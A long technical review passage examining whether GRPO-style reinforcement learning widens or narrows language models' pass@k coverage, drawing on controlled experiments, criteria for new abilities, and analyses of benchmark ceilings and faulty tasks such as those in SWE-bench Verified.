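Pass@256 can stay steady because gains on some problems cancel out losses on others. Kim, Lee and Yoon (*Flat-RLVR*, 2026) counted both for two small models on five sets of competition problems. They called a problem solvable if the model solved it at least once in 256 attempts. After GRPO training, 6.3% of problems were no longer solvable for the Qwen model and 5.4% were newly solvable, which they interpreted as a net loss of ability. For the Llama model, 6.9% were no longer solvable and 10.4% were newly solvable.

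These percentages are averages over the five benchmarks, so a 30-problem contest counts as much as the 500 problems of MATH500. Converting them to problem counts changes the result for Qwen.

| Model | Lost, average of benchmarks | Gained, average of benchmarks | Lost, of 630 problems | Gained, of 630 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 6.3% | 5.4% | 13 | 17 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 6.9% | 10.4% | 20 | 50 |

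Luck accounts for some of the movement in both directions. If a model's success rate on a problem is 1 in 256, it has a 63% chance of solving the problem in 256 attempts. If the same model makes two sets of 256 attempts, there is a 46% chance that only one set will include a correct answer. The token limits were also very low, at 1,024 for two of the benchmarks and 2,048 for the other three, so some gains may have come from learning to write shorter answers.

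The same researchers found a much clearer loss in programming. On MBPP, a set of basic Python problems, GRPO raised a Qwen model's pass@1 from 42.3% to 56.7% and lowered its pass@256 from 91.5% to 85.6%. These scores are averages over three runs, precise to within about a point. Guessing is unlikely to explain the drop, although weak tests could have raised the base model's score.

Reinforcement learning can therefore increase or decrease coverage. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that the direction depends on the training data, the benchmark and the base model. After training on mathematics, for example, one Qwen model's coverage grew on BoxNet, a planning benchmark, but shrank on AIME 2024. The paper also proves that reweighting the strategies a model already has can produce either result, so wider coverage does not by itself show that a model has learned a new strategy.

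### How training can shrink coverage

Training a model by rewarding correct answers can make it lose some of them. With unlimited attempts, this kind of training would raise the success rate on every problem where it was above zero. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, by Todd Zhou, attributes the losses to the small number of attempts used in real training.

In GRPO, the model makes a group of attempts at each problem, often eight. The algorithm scores each attempt by subtracting the group's average reward from that attempt's reward and dividing the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If one attempt in eight succeeds, it scores about 2.6 and each failure scores about −0.4. If all eight fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

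For a problem with a success rate of 1%, the chance that all eight attempts fail is 0.99^8, or 92%.

| Success rate on the problem | Groups of eight with no success |
|---|---|
| 0.2% | 98.4% |
| 1% | 92.3% |
| 5% | 66.3% |
| 10% | 43.0% |

Even after ten groups, there is a 45% chance that the model has not produced a correct solution to the problem it solves 1% of the time. Meanwhile, training on easier problems keeps changing the model. The model uses the same parameters for every problem, so an update that favours the approach that works on easy problems also affects how it attempts hard ones. If that approach fails on the hard problem, correct solutions become even rarer. *POPE* (2026) calls this competition between problems "ray interference".

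The process can be self-reinforcing. If the success rate on a problem falls from 1% to 0.1%, the share of groups with no success rises from 92% to 99%, so the model has even less chance to recover. Pass@1 on that problem drops by only 0.9 percentage points, but pass@256 drops from 92% to 23%.

### Testing the explanation

Kim, Shrestha and colleagues proposed much the same explanation in 2025, and they tracked individual MATH500 problems through training. Of the 78 problems the base model solved in 65 to 128 of 256 attempts, 65 moved into a higher band and one moved down. Of the 18 it solved one to four times, three fell to zero. The improvement on the easier problems is clear, but the three losses could be due to chance, because a problem with a true success rate of 2 in 256 has a 13% chance of scoring zero in a fresh set of 256 attempts. Overall, pass@256 fell from 97.2% to 97.0%, a difference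 of one problem.

Zhou tested the explanation by changing the training. The base model first attempted each problem eight times. If any attempt succeeded, training went ahead as usual, but if all eight failed, the algorithm replaced the usual update with a penalty for moving away from the base model's output. Zhou expected this "anchoring" to protect the model's ability to solve problems with success rates between about 0.2% and 10%, which a model can solve with enough attempts but seldom solves in eight.

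| Qwen2.5-7B on competition problems | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| Ordinary GRPO, average of three runs | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| GRPO with anchoring, average of three runs | 29.0% | 73.0% |

Simpler remedies helped less. Applying a penalty to every problem gave a pass@256 of 70.3% and a pass@1 of 23.8%. Training the unprotected model for 300 steps instead of 1,000 gave 70.2% and 25.0%, which fits the losses late in training that Yue and colleagues observed. Zhou ran each of these alternatives only once.

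On a separate set of 3,000 problems, ordinary GRPO lowered pass@256 by 39 points on the problems that Zhou expected to be at risk, while anchoring raised it by about 2 points. But some of the reported figures are hard to reconcile. Ordinary GRPO lost an average of 654 at-risk problems but only 201 problems in total, which is impossible if both counts cover the same set. On two benchmarks, the pass@1 and pass@256 scores of the base model and one GRPO run also match those of Yue and colleagues to the decimal, although their run had 150 steps and Zhou's had 1,000. Zhou describes the results as direct measurements and doesn't explain the match. The experiment supports the explanation, but it needs repeating before it counts as strong evidence.

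*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) separately supports the idea that training on easy problems narrows coverage. The researchers trained several versions of a model, each using only updates from problems with a given number of successes in eight attempts, such as zero, one, four or eight. Updates from problems with no successes raised pass@256 above the base model's on two benchmarks, while updates from problems with more successes could lower it, and the drop grew with the number of successes. Hard problems can therefore widen coverage when easier ones don't dominate the training.

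### Training on pass@k itself

Ordinary RLVR trains a model to raise pass@1, so developers who care about large k might train it to raise pass@k instead. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) credits Tang and colleagues with first proposing this for language models. Rewarding a model for at least one success in k attempts is meant to keep its attempts varied.

Training follows the gradient, the direction of change in the parameters that raises the objective fastest. For one problem, the chain rule of calculus gives

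gradient of pass@k = k(1 − p)^(k − 1) × gradient of p.

Training on pass@k multiplies each problem's update from ordinary training by a weight that depends on the model's success rate on that problem.

| Success rate (p) | Weight when k = 8 |
|---|---|
| 1% | 7.5 |
| 10% | 3.8 |
| 50% | 0.06 |
| 90% | 0.0000008 |

Yu argues from this formula that pass@k is a useful diagnostic but a poor objective. For any one problem, its gradient points in the same direction as that of pass@1 and differs only in size. When p is close to zero, the weight is large, but the algorithm has to estimate the gradient from the model's attempts. If they all fail, the estimate is zero, and multiplying it by 7.5 still gives zero. When p is close to 1, the weight is close to zero, so training does little to make the model fully reliable.

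Yu also shows that pass@k and pass@1 converge as a model settles on one solution that works, so extra attempts waste computing power. Developers can use the two scores as a diagnostic, because a low pass@1 with a high pass@k means that a model can find correct solutions but rarely does. Yu recommends training methods that directly encourage a model to explore.

*Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that the argument about direction holds for a single problem but not for a whole training set. Suppose an update would raise the success rate on one problem from 50% to 52% and lower it on another from 1% to 0.5%. Ordinary training would favor the update because the average success rate rises. Training on pass@8 would oppose it because the drop on the harder problem counts about 120 times as much per percentage point as the gain on the easier one. An update can also raise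 average pass@k while lowering average pass@1, so training on pass@k can lower pass@1.

This reweighting can't supply correct solutions that the model never samples, but it reduces the influence of the easier problems that, in Zhou's explanation, push rare solutions out. It also makes the crossover less surprising, because a success rate of 1% adds almost nothing to pass@1, so ordinary RLVR provides little incentive to preserve it.

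Training a model on a particular pass@k may not be the best way to raise that score. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared this approach with MaxRL, which combines the learning signals from many values of k. MaxRL scored higher at every k tested, including on pass@16 when the other model had been trained on pass@16.

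## Evidence that reinforcement learning can add abilities

To show that training gave a model a new ability, researchers need to know what the model could do before. That is hard with ordinary language models because nobody knows everything in their initial training text. Several groups have therefore trained small models from scratch on artificial tasks and then applied reinforcement learning. The resulting models solved problems that the starting models almost never solved, provided the starting models already had the component skills. Studies of larger models on ordinary benchmarks report similar gains, but these results are harder to interpret.

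### Arithmetic just beyond the familiar range

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, generated word problems on topics such as the animals in a zoo. They built each problem from a computer-generated map of which quantities depended on which others, so they could choose how many arithmetic operations it needed. They trained models with 100 million parameters, tiny by current standards, on 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations. Then they applied GRPO, using problems from one of four difficulty ranges. An attempt passed only if the answer and every intermediate step were right, so lucky guesses are unlikely to have affected the scores.

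| Operations per problem | Base model with 128 attempts | Change in pass@128 after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 10 (familiar) | Solves nearly all | None |
| 11 to 14 | Solves some | Up to 42 points higher |
| 15 to 20 | Solves almost none | Higher after training on 11 to 14 operations |

On the familiar problems, training raised pass@1 but not pass@128. On the longer ones, whether pass@128 rose depended on the problems used for training. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations raised it consistently, because the base model usually failed these problems but sometimes solved them. Zhang, Neubig and Yue call this range the model's "edge of competence". Their result fits the previous section's explanation that a model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail.

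The gain on problems with 15 to 20 operations is more striking, because the model was trained only on problems with 11 to 14. But this gain may still have come from greater consistency on single operations, which compounds over a long problem. For example, if a model's success rate on each of 18 operations rose from 70% to 85%, its pass@128 would rise from 19% to 99.9%.

A second experiment tested how much a model has to know beforehand. The initial training included problems with up to 20 operations in one story setting, but only the simplest problems, with two operations, in a second setting. When those simple problems made up 0.1% of the data or less, reinforcement learning did not help the model with harder problems in the second setting. When they made up 1%, reinforcement learning helped even with 20-operation problems, and pass@128 rose by up to 60 points. The initial training data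 contained 10 billion tokens, so 1% was about 100 million tokens, which gave the model plenty of examples of the basics.

### A puzzle in which every step can be checked

*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) uses a letter puzzle to study what a trained model does differently. The rules allow certain strings to be replaced with a single letter. Suppose *nd* can become *q*, *iq* can become *s*, and *qs* can become *a*. A player can then reduce *ndiq* to *a* in three steps (*ndiq* → *qiq* → *qs* → *a*).

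The researchers first trained a small model on random chains of single steps, some shrinking a string and some expanding a letter. Then they gave it long words to reduce to a target letter, with a limit of 256 tokens per attempt. At difficulty 1, a solution that takes one step at a time fits within the limit. At difficulty 2 it is one step too long, and each higher level adds another step. The model therefore has to find a shorter route to solve problems above difficulty 1.

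| Attempts per problem | Difficulty 1 | Difficulty 2 | Difficulty 3 | Difficulty 4 | Difficulty 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 50.0% | 6.3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 256 | 50.0% | 12.5% | 6.3% | 0% | 0% |
| 1,024 | 62.5% | 18.8% | 6.3% | 0% | 0% |

These scores are for the base model, on 16 problems at each level. The base model solved none of the 32 problems at the two hardest levels in 1,024 attempts per problem, so its average success rate on them is below about 0.01%. After GRPO, the model solved problems at those levels within 16 attempts, although its training had included only difficulties 1 to 3.

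The model did so by merging steps. Some shortcuts combined two successive steps, such as turning qiq straight into a, and others carried out two separate steps at once, such as turning ndiq into qs. The initial training had contained neither kind. Shortcuts of the first kind began to spread after about 5,000 rounds of training and outnumbered single steps after about 12,500. By the end, most of them were ones the model had already used at earlier stages.

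The reward depended only on the format and the final letter, so the model could also have earned it with steps that broke the rules. Rejection fine-tuning, a simpler method that trains a model to imitate only its own successful attempts, did produce many such steps. With this method, performance improved faster than with GRPO at first but then levelled off.

Abdulsalam and colleagues attribute the difference to how each method treats an invalid step in a successful attempt. Suppose two of four attempts succeed, and the same invalid step appears in one successful attempt and both failed ones. Rejection fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce the step along with the rest of the successful attempt. GRPO makes the step less likely because it is more common among the failed attempts.

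The initial training also mattered. Models that had seen many shrinking steps in a row later developed shortcuts, while a model that had seen a similar share of shrinking steps, but fewer in a row, developed far fewer shortcuts.

The experiment's main weakness is that the token limit creates the difficulty. With a longer limit, the base model might have solved the same problems one step at a time. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the trained model learned a new method than that it can solve a new kind of problem. During training, the software also drew each token from only the five most likely. If the researchers applied the same restriction when they tested the base model, it may have been unable to produce some solutions.

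### The same result in a pretrained model

The researchers repeated the test with Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model about a hundred times larger. The task was to simplify logic circuits, which combine true-or-false inputs through gates such as AND and OR. They replaced the names of the gates with meaningless symbols so that the model could not rely on what it had read about logic. They first used supervised training to teach it what the symbols meant and how to remove one gate at a time. They then trained it with GRPO, with a limit of 128 tokens.

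Before GRPO, the model solved 39 of 40 circuits that fitted within the limit, but rarely solved longer ones even in 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, with 16 attempts, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 circuits at four increasing levels of difficulty. All of these solutions used a shortcut, and an exact check of the logic found no invalid steps.

The model had learned the shortcuts as a general method, not just as memorised strings, but the method covered only closely related cases. When the researchers changed the variable names in every problem, the model still applied the two shortcuts it had needed in training wherever they were relevant (42 of 42 test circuits). It also applied a third, which training had never required, on 7 of 9 circuits. All three remove a part of the circuit whose value never changes. The model never used a fourth shortcut, which has a different structure, in 11 opportunities.

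### Recombining known skills

Other controlled studies also suggest that reinforcement learning is better at combining skills than at supplying missing ones. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) applied the same reinforcement learning to two models. The first had already learned the component skills separately. After reinforcement learning, it still outperformed its starting version at large k, in a test of up to 512 attempts. The second had already been trained on the combined tasks with supervised learning, and its starting version matched the final one by 32 attempts.

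In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model learned to write programs that simulate bouncing objects. Before reinforcement learning, it almost never succeeded on the test problems. Afterwards, it could handle harder versions of the training problems, with smaller gains as difficulty rose, and could combine features it had practised separately. Its success rate stayed near zero on problems with qualitatively different motion, such as special repeating paths.

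Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied the structure of solutions to Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. The expression (2 + 3) × (4 + 5) splits the work evenly in two, while 2 + (3 × (4 + 5)) nests the operations one inside another. Both use three operations, but models mastered the balanced form first and remained weak on expressions nested to the right. The models also solved problems with more numbers than in training and produced structures they had not practised. A pass@k score would not show these differences, because it records only whether the model reached the target.

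### Gains in larger models

*SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applied the same simple form of reinforcement learning to ten base models, using about 8,000 mathematics problems for each. On two American school competitions, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, the trained Mistral-24B scored 13 to 30 points higher on pass@k than its base model at values of k up to 128. The results showed no sign of the crossover that Yue and colleagues found in other models.

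The starting model may explain the difference, since a model that rarely checks its work has more to gain from learning to do so. Zeng and colleagues found that the Qwen2.5 models, which Yue and colleagues mainly tested in mathematics, often checked their work even before reinforcement learning, while Mistral-24B almost never did. After training, about half of Mistral-24B's responses included behaviour such as checking an answer or abandoning a failed approach.

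Some of the gap could come from base models failing to stop or to follow instructions, which Zeng and colleagues note often happens early in training. If these failures were random, 128 attempts would make up for most of them, so they would be unlikely to explain a gap of at least 13 points. But a model that almost always runs past the token limit on hard problems would gain little from more attempts. The two contests also have only 70 problems between them, so 13 points is about nine problems.

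In the largest experiment of this kind, *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a trillion-parameter base model from the Chinese company Ant Group without using human-written solutions. They found that pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. They think reinforcement learning works in two phases, "discovery", in which the model finds new ways to solve problems, followed by "sharpening", in which it becomes more consistent at using them.

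Both halves of the curve have other possible explanations. The base model rarely wrote out its reasoning, and the reward included a point for using the required format, so part of the early rise may reflect learning to present a complete answer. The researchers also raised the response limit in training from about 4,000 tokens to 64,000, which gave the model room for longer solutions. The levelling off could be a ceiling effect. By the end of the first stage, the model solved 89.1% of AIME 2024 problems with one attempt, and pass@1024 can't rise much on a test where single attempts already succeed that often.

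Tang and colleagues regard the knowledge from initial training as a "rigid upper bound". They say the discovery phase unlocks abilities that were dormant in the model, and argue that reinforcement learning can't supply a mathematical concept that is new to the model. This is closer to Yue and colleagues' position than the rising curve suggests.

### Adding a few solutions from a teacher

If a model never solves a problem, reinforcement learning has no successful attempt to reinforce. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) tried to get around this in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They measured which training problems a model could solve within 256 attempts, and picked 20 to 43 that it solved rarely or not at all. The model learned from a teacher's solutions to these problems, then went through ordinary GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty. They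 repeated this cycle three times.

Across five models and three benchmarks, combining RLVR with a teacher's solutions raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. The comparison doesn't show that reinforcement learning alone produced the gain, because ordinary RLVR received no teacher solutions. A third version, trained only on the teacher's solutions, would have shown how much each part contributed.

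Some of the starting scores are also suspiciously low. Cai and colleagues report that Qwen3-8B solved 20.3% of MATH500 problems with one attempt, while Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, measured 76.0% for the base version of the same model. The size of the gap suggests cut-off or badly formatted answers, which a few dozen well-organised examples could help fix. Cai and colleagues also report that the number of unsolved problems fell from 538 to 350 across the five models, but for one model they count 86 unsolved problems at the start, while its pass@256 scores imply 53.

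### Agents that search for information

Zhai and colleagues tested their distinction between ability and efficiency on AI agents that can search for information. They extended pass@k to PASS@(k,T), the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each attempt can use up to T rounds of search. T matters because some questions need several searches in sequence. To find the nationality of a film's director, for example, an agent first has to find out who directed the film. If it can search only once per attempt, more attempts will not help unless it already knows part of the answer.

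Zhai and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 200 questions with GRPO and another on expert solutions to the same questions. They gave all three models, including the original base model, 64 attempts at 100 questions of each type, with up to five searches per attempt on the search questions. On "bridge" questions, where the second search depends on the first, the base model solved 77, the GRPO model 81 and the model trained on expert solutions 73. With a single attempt, the base model scored 36.3% and the GRPO model 33.5%. The GRPO model overtook the base model at about four attempts, which is the reverse of the usual crossover.

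The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning expanded what the agent could do. But the GRPO model gained only five bridge questions and lost one, which could easily be due to chance. If training had made no difference, each question that only one of the two models solved would be equally likely to have been solved by either model. By an exact test, six such questions would then split 5 to 1 or more unevenly, in either direction, with probability 14/64, or 0.22.

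| Comparison | Solved only by the first model | Solved only by the second | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO and base, mathematics without search | 3 | 3 | 1.00 |
| GRPO and base, two independent searches | 5 | 1 | 0.22 |
| GRPO and base, bridge questions | 5 | 1 | 0.22 |
| Expert solutions and base, bridge questions | 3 | 7 | 0.34 |
| GRPO and expert solutions, bridge questions | 9 | 1 | 0.02 |

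Only the last comparison passes the usual threshold of 0.05, and it warrants some caution because it is one of five. It suggests that GRPO works better than imitating experts on these tasks, partly because imitation seems to have made the model worse, but it does not show that GRPO improved on the base model.

The counts are identical for bridge questions and questions with two independent searches, although Zhai and colleagues call the first gain substantial and the second small. Across both types, GRPO gained ten questions and lost two (p = 0.04). That is modest evidence that training helped with search in general, but not that bridge questions benefited most. Each p-value also covers only one training run, and another run might have gained and lost different questions.

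The agent does not seem to have learned to search in longer chains. On bridge questions, results for both the base and GRPO models levelled off after two searches. The researchers think training shifted the agent towards strategies it already used, without adding many new ones. They still call the result an expansion of ability, because the agent solved questions that the base model had failed 64 times.

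### When the base model leaves no room for a gain

At any k, the largest improvement a comparison can show is the gap between the base model's pass@k and 100%. In the study by Cai and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had a pass@256 of 95.4% on MATH500 before training, so training could add at most 4.6 points. On AIME 2024 it started at 46.7%, so training could add up to 53.3 points.

| Benchmark | Pass@256 before | Pass@256 after | Largest possible gain | Actual gain |
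|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 95.4% | 96.2% | 4.6 points | 0.8 points (4 problems) |
| AIME 2024 | 46.7% | 60.0% | 53.3 points | 13.3 points (4 problems) |

The gain was four problems on each benchmark. It looks negligible on MATH500, which has 500 problems, and large on AIME, which has 30.

If a base model solves 95% of a benchmark at large k, training can make it fail many problems it used to solve, but it can gain at most the remaining 5%. Comparisons on easy benchmarks therefore tend to favour the view that reinforcement learning only improves consistency or narrows coverage. For example, the base model in Zhang, Neubig and Yue's study already solved nearly all the familiar arithmetic problems within 128 attempts, so the lack of improvement on them doesn't show that training can't add abilities.

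Raising k gives stronger evidence that the base model can't solve the problems it still fails, but it worsens the ceiling effect by leaving fewer such problems. Weak graders and lucky guesses can also push the base model's score to the ceiling, even if the model can't really solve the problems.

The obvious way to avoid a benchmark ceiling is to use harder problems. Another is to take only the problems the base model failed and count how many the trained model solves. This count is biased towards the trained model, because the base model will have failed some of those problems only through bad luck. A fair test gives the base model a second set of attempts at those problems and compares the trained model's results with the results of that second set.

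### Where rare success ends and inability begins

Zhai and colleagues define a new ability as one that the base model lacks "at any sampling budget". Taken literally, this definition rules out almost every ability, because a model that gives every possible text a nonzero probability would eventually solve any problem with a solution that fits within the token limit. Even an untrained model that picks tokens at random would do so. Settings such as top-p can reduce some probabilities to zero, but then the result depends on those settings as well as on what the model has learned.

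A useful definition of an ability has to specify how many attempts a model gets. For example, Abdulsalam and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B circuit problems that a model can solve within the token limit only by merging steps. If the base model solved such a problem once in 20,000 attempts and the trained model solved it once in four, whether training added an ability would depend on how many attempts the definition allows.

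| Criterion for "the base model could already do it" | Did training add an ability? |
|---|---|
| It would succeed with unlimited attempts | No |
| It succeeds within 1,024 attempts | Yes, in 95% of experiments |
| It succeeds within 100,000 attempts | No, in 99% of experiments |
| A success costs less than $10 on average, with automatic checking | No |
| A success costs less than $10 on average, with a person checking every answer | Yes |
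| At least one of its solutions merges steps | No |
| It merges steps regularly, on many different circuits | Yes |

Most studies give the base model a fixed number of attempts and count a problem as unsolved if all of them fail. This rule is easy to apply, but the number is arbitrary. All 29 problems that Du and colleagues examined would count as new abilities if the base model had one attempt at each, but none would if it had 64. If the model solves a problem about once in the allowed number of attempts, two identical experiments can also give different results by chance.

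Cai and colleagues sort problems into five groups instead of labeling each one solvable or unsolvable. The groups depend on whether the first success comes at attempt 1, by attempt 8, 32 or 256, or not at all. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* uses four groups, from "solved-easy" to "out-of-reach". These groups show how much a model's performance on a problem changed during training. Going from no successes in 256 attempts to success on the first is a much larger change than going from needing 300 attempts to needing 200, although both cross the 256-attempt cutoff.

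Counting attempts treats them all as equally expensive. A cost-based criterion instead compares the cost of a success before and after training. In the circuit example, the base model needs 20,000 attempts on average. At up to 128 tokens each, they use at most about 2.6 million tokens, which cost $2.60 at an assumed price of $1 per million. The trained model needs four attempts, which cost a small fraction of a cent. If software can check the answers, anyone could already get a solution from the base model for about three dollars. If a person has to spend a minute checking each answer, checking takes 333 hours for the base model and four minutes for the trained model.

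Comparing models at equal k can also make a trained model's gains look larger than they are if its answers are longer. In the experiment by Zhang, Lu and colleagues, the base model's answers to AIME problems averaged 3,248 tokens and the trained model's averaged 6,504. With 256 attempts each, the trained model therefore writes about twice as much. The base model would get about 512 attempts with the same number of tokens. Studies that compare models at equal k usually ignore this difference.

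**Strategies.** The third approach is to examine how the model solves a problem. In the circuit example, the base model's one success in 20,000 attempts also contains a merged step, so it did not entirely lack the method. But the trained model uses the method routinely, including on circuits it has never seen. This criterion can also conflict with the others in the opposite direction. With a longer token limit, the base model might solve the same circuit one gate at a time, in which case the trained model would have a new method but would not have solved a new problem.

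Strategies are easiest to judge in artificial tasks, where software can classify every step, but in ordinary mathematics researchers have to look for indirect signs. Zhang, Lu and colleagues did so by using a trained model to guide its own base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on 120 AIME problems. Reinforcement learning had raised pass@1 on these problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. The base model wrote the solutions, but wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differed, the researchers substituted the trained model's token. These substitutions, at about 4% of positions, raised the base model's pass@1 to 18.4%, which closed 90.5% of the gap between the two models.

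Making the base model start its answer with the word "Alright", as the trained model usually did, raised pass@1 to 13.2%. Keeping that opening but using the base model's own most likely token at the points where the two models disagreed gave 14.7%, so the rest of the gain came from the trained model's particular choices. The researchers also tried power sampling, a method that favours whole answers with a high probability under the base model. On AIME it brought no consistent gain, although more of its answers ended without a result. If reinforcement learning had only strengthened the base model's existing preferences, power sampling should have worked better.

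The base model could therefore write nearly all of a good solution but often made the wrong choice at a few decisive points. Substituting one token can change everything that follows, and the guided answers were almost twice as long as the base model's own. Whether better choices at 4% of positions count as a new strategy depends partly on how the term is defined. But the experiment shows that a model can have most of the skills a problem requires and still rarely solve it.

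## How benchmarks reach their ceiling

A benchmark loses much of its value before any model scores 100%. As scores climb, the same gain in ability raises them by less, and faulty questions can keep them below 100%. When scores stop rising, the models may have mastered the subject, or it may be that the test can no longer detect improvement.

### Equal gains in ability, smaller gains in score

Statisticians often describe the chance of a right answer with a logistic curve,

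success rate = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)),

where x is the model's ability minus the difficulty of the question. Each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success, the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, by e, or about 2.7. For a model that scores 50%, the odds go from 1 to 1 to about 2.7 to 1, which is a score of 73%. A model that scores 95% has odds of 19 to 1. The same improvement raises them to about 52 to 1, but the score only reaches 98.1%.

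| Ability above difficulty (x) | Score | Gain from the last unit | Score if 5% of questions are unpassable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | | 47.5% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 23.1 points | 69.5% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 15.0 points | 83.7% |
| 3 | 95.3% | 7.2 points | 90.5% |
| 4 | 98.2% | 2.9 points | 93.3% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 1.1 points | 94.4% |

The table assumes that all questions are equally difficult. A real benchmark mixes easy and hard questions, which stretches the curve out, but the curve still flattens near the top.

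The step from 95% to 98.1% looks small, yet it removes more than 60% of the failures, which adds up over a long task.

Random error also shrinks near the top, but not fast enough to make up for the smaller gains. On a 400-question test, the standard error is 2.5 points at a score of 50% and 1.1 points at 95%. Moving the score by one standard error takes an improvement of 0.1 units of ability near 50% and 0.23 units near 95%. The test would need about five times as many questions to measure ability as precisely at 95% as at 50%, and about 13 times as many at 98%.

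*SimGuide* (Shah, 2026) shows the effect on a small scale. The benchmark has 47 planning tasks in which a user's preferences conflict, such as when a work deadline clashes with family plans. Shah gave each model information about the user in a standard form, then compared that form with five alternatives, including a selection of the user's past decisions and no information at all. For each comparison, Shah calculated the smallest true difference that the test would detect 80% of the time, and counted a result only if the observed difference was larger.

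| Model | Average score, standard form | Tasks with full marks | Differences large enough to count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.710 | 2 of 47 | 5 of 5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.828 | 8 of 47 | 3 of 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.954 | 35 of 47 | 2 of 5 |

One alternative, adding a worked example to each preference, raised Llama's score by 0.094 and Claude's by 0.002. Claude may not need examples, or the tasks may be too easy to show that they help. Claude already had full marks on 35 tasks, so we can't tell which from these results. The comparison between models is also slightly uneven, because Claude made one attempt at each task and the others made five. An earlier version of the study reported that worked examples helped every model, but Shah withdrew that conclusion after correcting errors in the evaluation software.

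### Questions that nobody can get right

If 5% of a benchmark's questions have wrong answers in the key, a perfect test-taker scores 95%. The last column of the first table shows how this adds to the compression. Between the fourth and fifth units of ability, the score rises by only 1.1 points, to within a point of the 95% limit.

*Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) checked 15 benchmarks or parts of benchmarks for flawed questions. The researchers gave each question to several leading models. If the models agreed with one another but not with the answer key, the key was probably wrong. If they disagreed among themselves, the question was probably unclear. In four cases, including the school word problems of GSM8K, the share of flawed questions was larger than the error rate that developers reported for leading models. A higher score on such a test could mean that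 a model has become better at matching the mistakes in the key.

Faults of this kind can halve a model's score. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) had experts review 152 failures on three benchmarks built from public sources. They attributed 148 to the benchmark or the grader and four to the model. On two of the benchmarks, a rule-based grader was the main cause. On the third, 18 of the 22 failures came from the benchmark itself. After the researchers removed flawed questions and corrected the marking, average accuracy rose by 46.0 points, to between 84.8% and 94.6%. The corrected scores may be slightly too high, because a review of failures can't find wrong answers that the grader marked correct.

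A benchmark's time limit can also cap scores. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the technical report that accompanies the model, reports a score of 82% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks. With corrected tasks and a four-hour limit, roughly four times the original, the model scored 92.1%. Since both changes were made at once, the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

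Finding faulty questions is laborious, but models' results can narrow the search. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) uses only a record of which models answered which questions correctly. On a sound question, the chance of a correct answer should approach 100% as models improve. The method looks for questions where that chance levels off below 100% and ranks them for people to check, since a sound but very hard question can produce a similar pattern. Many of the confirmed errors had simple origins, such as labels copied from an older source without rechecking or questions with no single best answer.

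Some errors escape automatic checks. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) traced cases in which the program that produced the reference answers and the program that checked them made the same mistake, so the two agreed. The paper also cites an audit of database-query benchmarks in which correcting the questions and reference answers could change the ranking of the methods. Faulty questions can therefore affect some methods' scores more than others.

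### SWE-bench Verified

The best-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that developers used as a standard measure of programming ability. OpenAI created it in 2024 by having software engineers remove bad tasks from a larger set, with three engineers reviewing each task. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and explained the decision in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were responsible for the slow progress.

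OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. The engineers found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%).

| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tests demand a detail that the description doesn't mention | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check for extra features that the description leaves out | 18.8% | 26 |
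| Other faults | 5.1% | 7 |

In one task, the tests import a function called get_annotation. The description never mentions this name, so a correct fix that uses a different name fails the tests. In another, the original programmer had fixed three problems, and the tests cover all three, but the description covers only one.

The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark. If no model could pass them, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, and the best model in February was within three points of that. But two months later, Anthropic reported a score of 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview. Even if the model solved all 418 other tasks, it must have passed at least 51 of the faulty ones in an average run.

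A model can therefore sometimes pass a faulty task. It can guess an obvious function name, and it gets better at guessing as it learns how programmers usually name things. It may also have seen the original fix during training.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement but withdrew the recommendation five months later, after auditing the benchmark's 731 public tasks. The best score on these tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In the audit, which OpenAI reported in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 tasks (27.4%) to be broken, while a panel of engineers put the number at 249 (34.1%).

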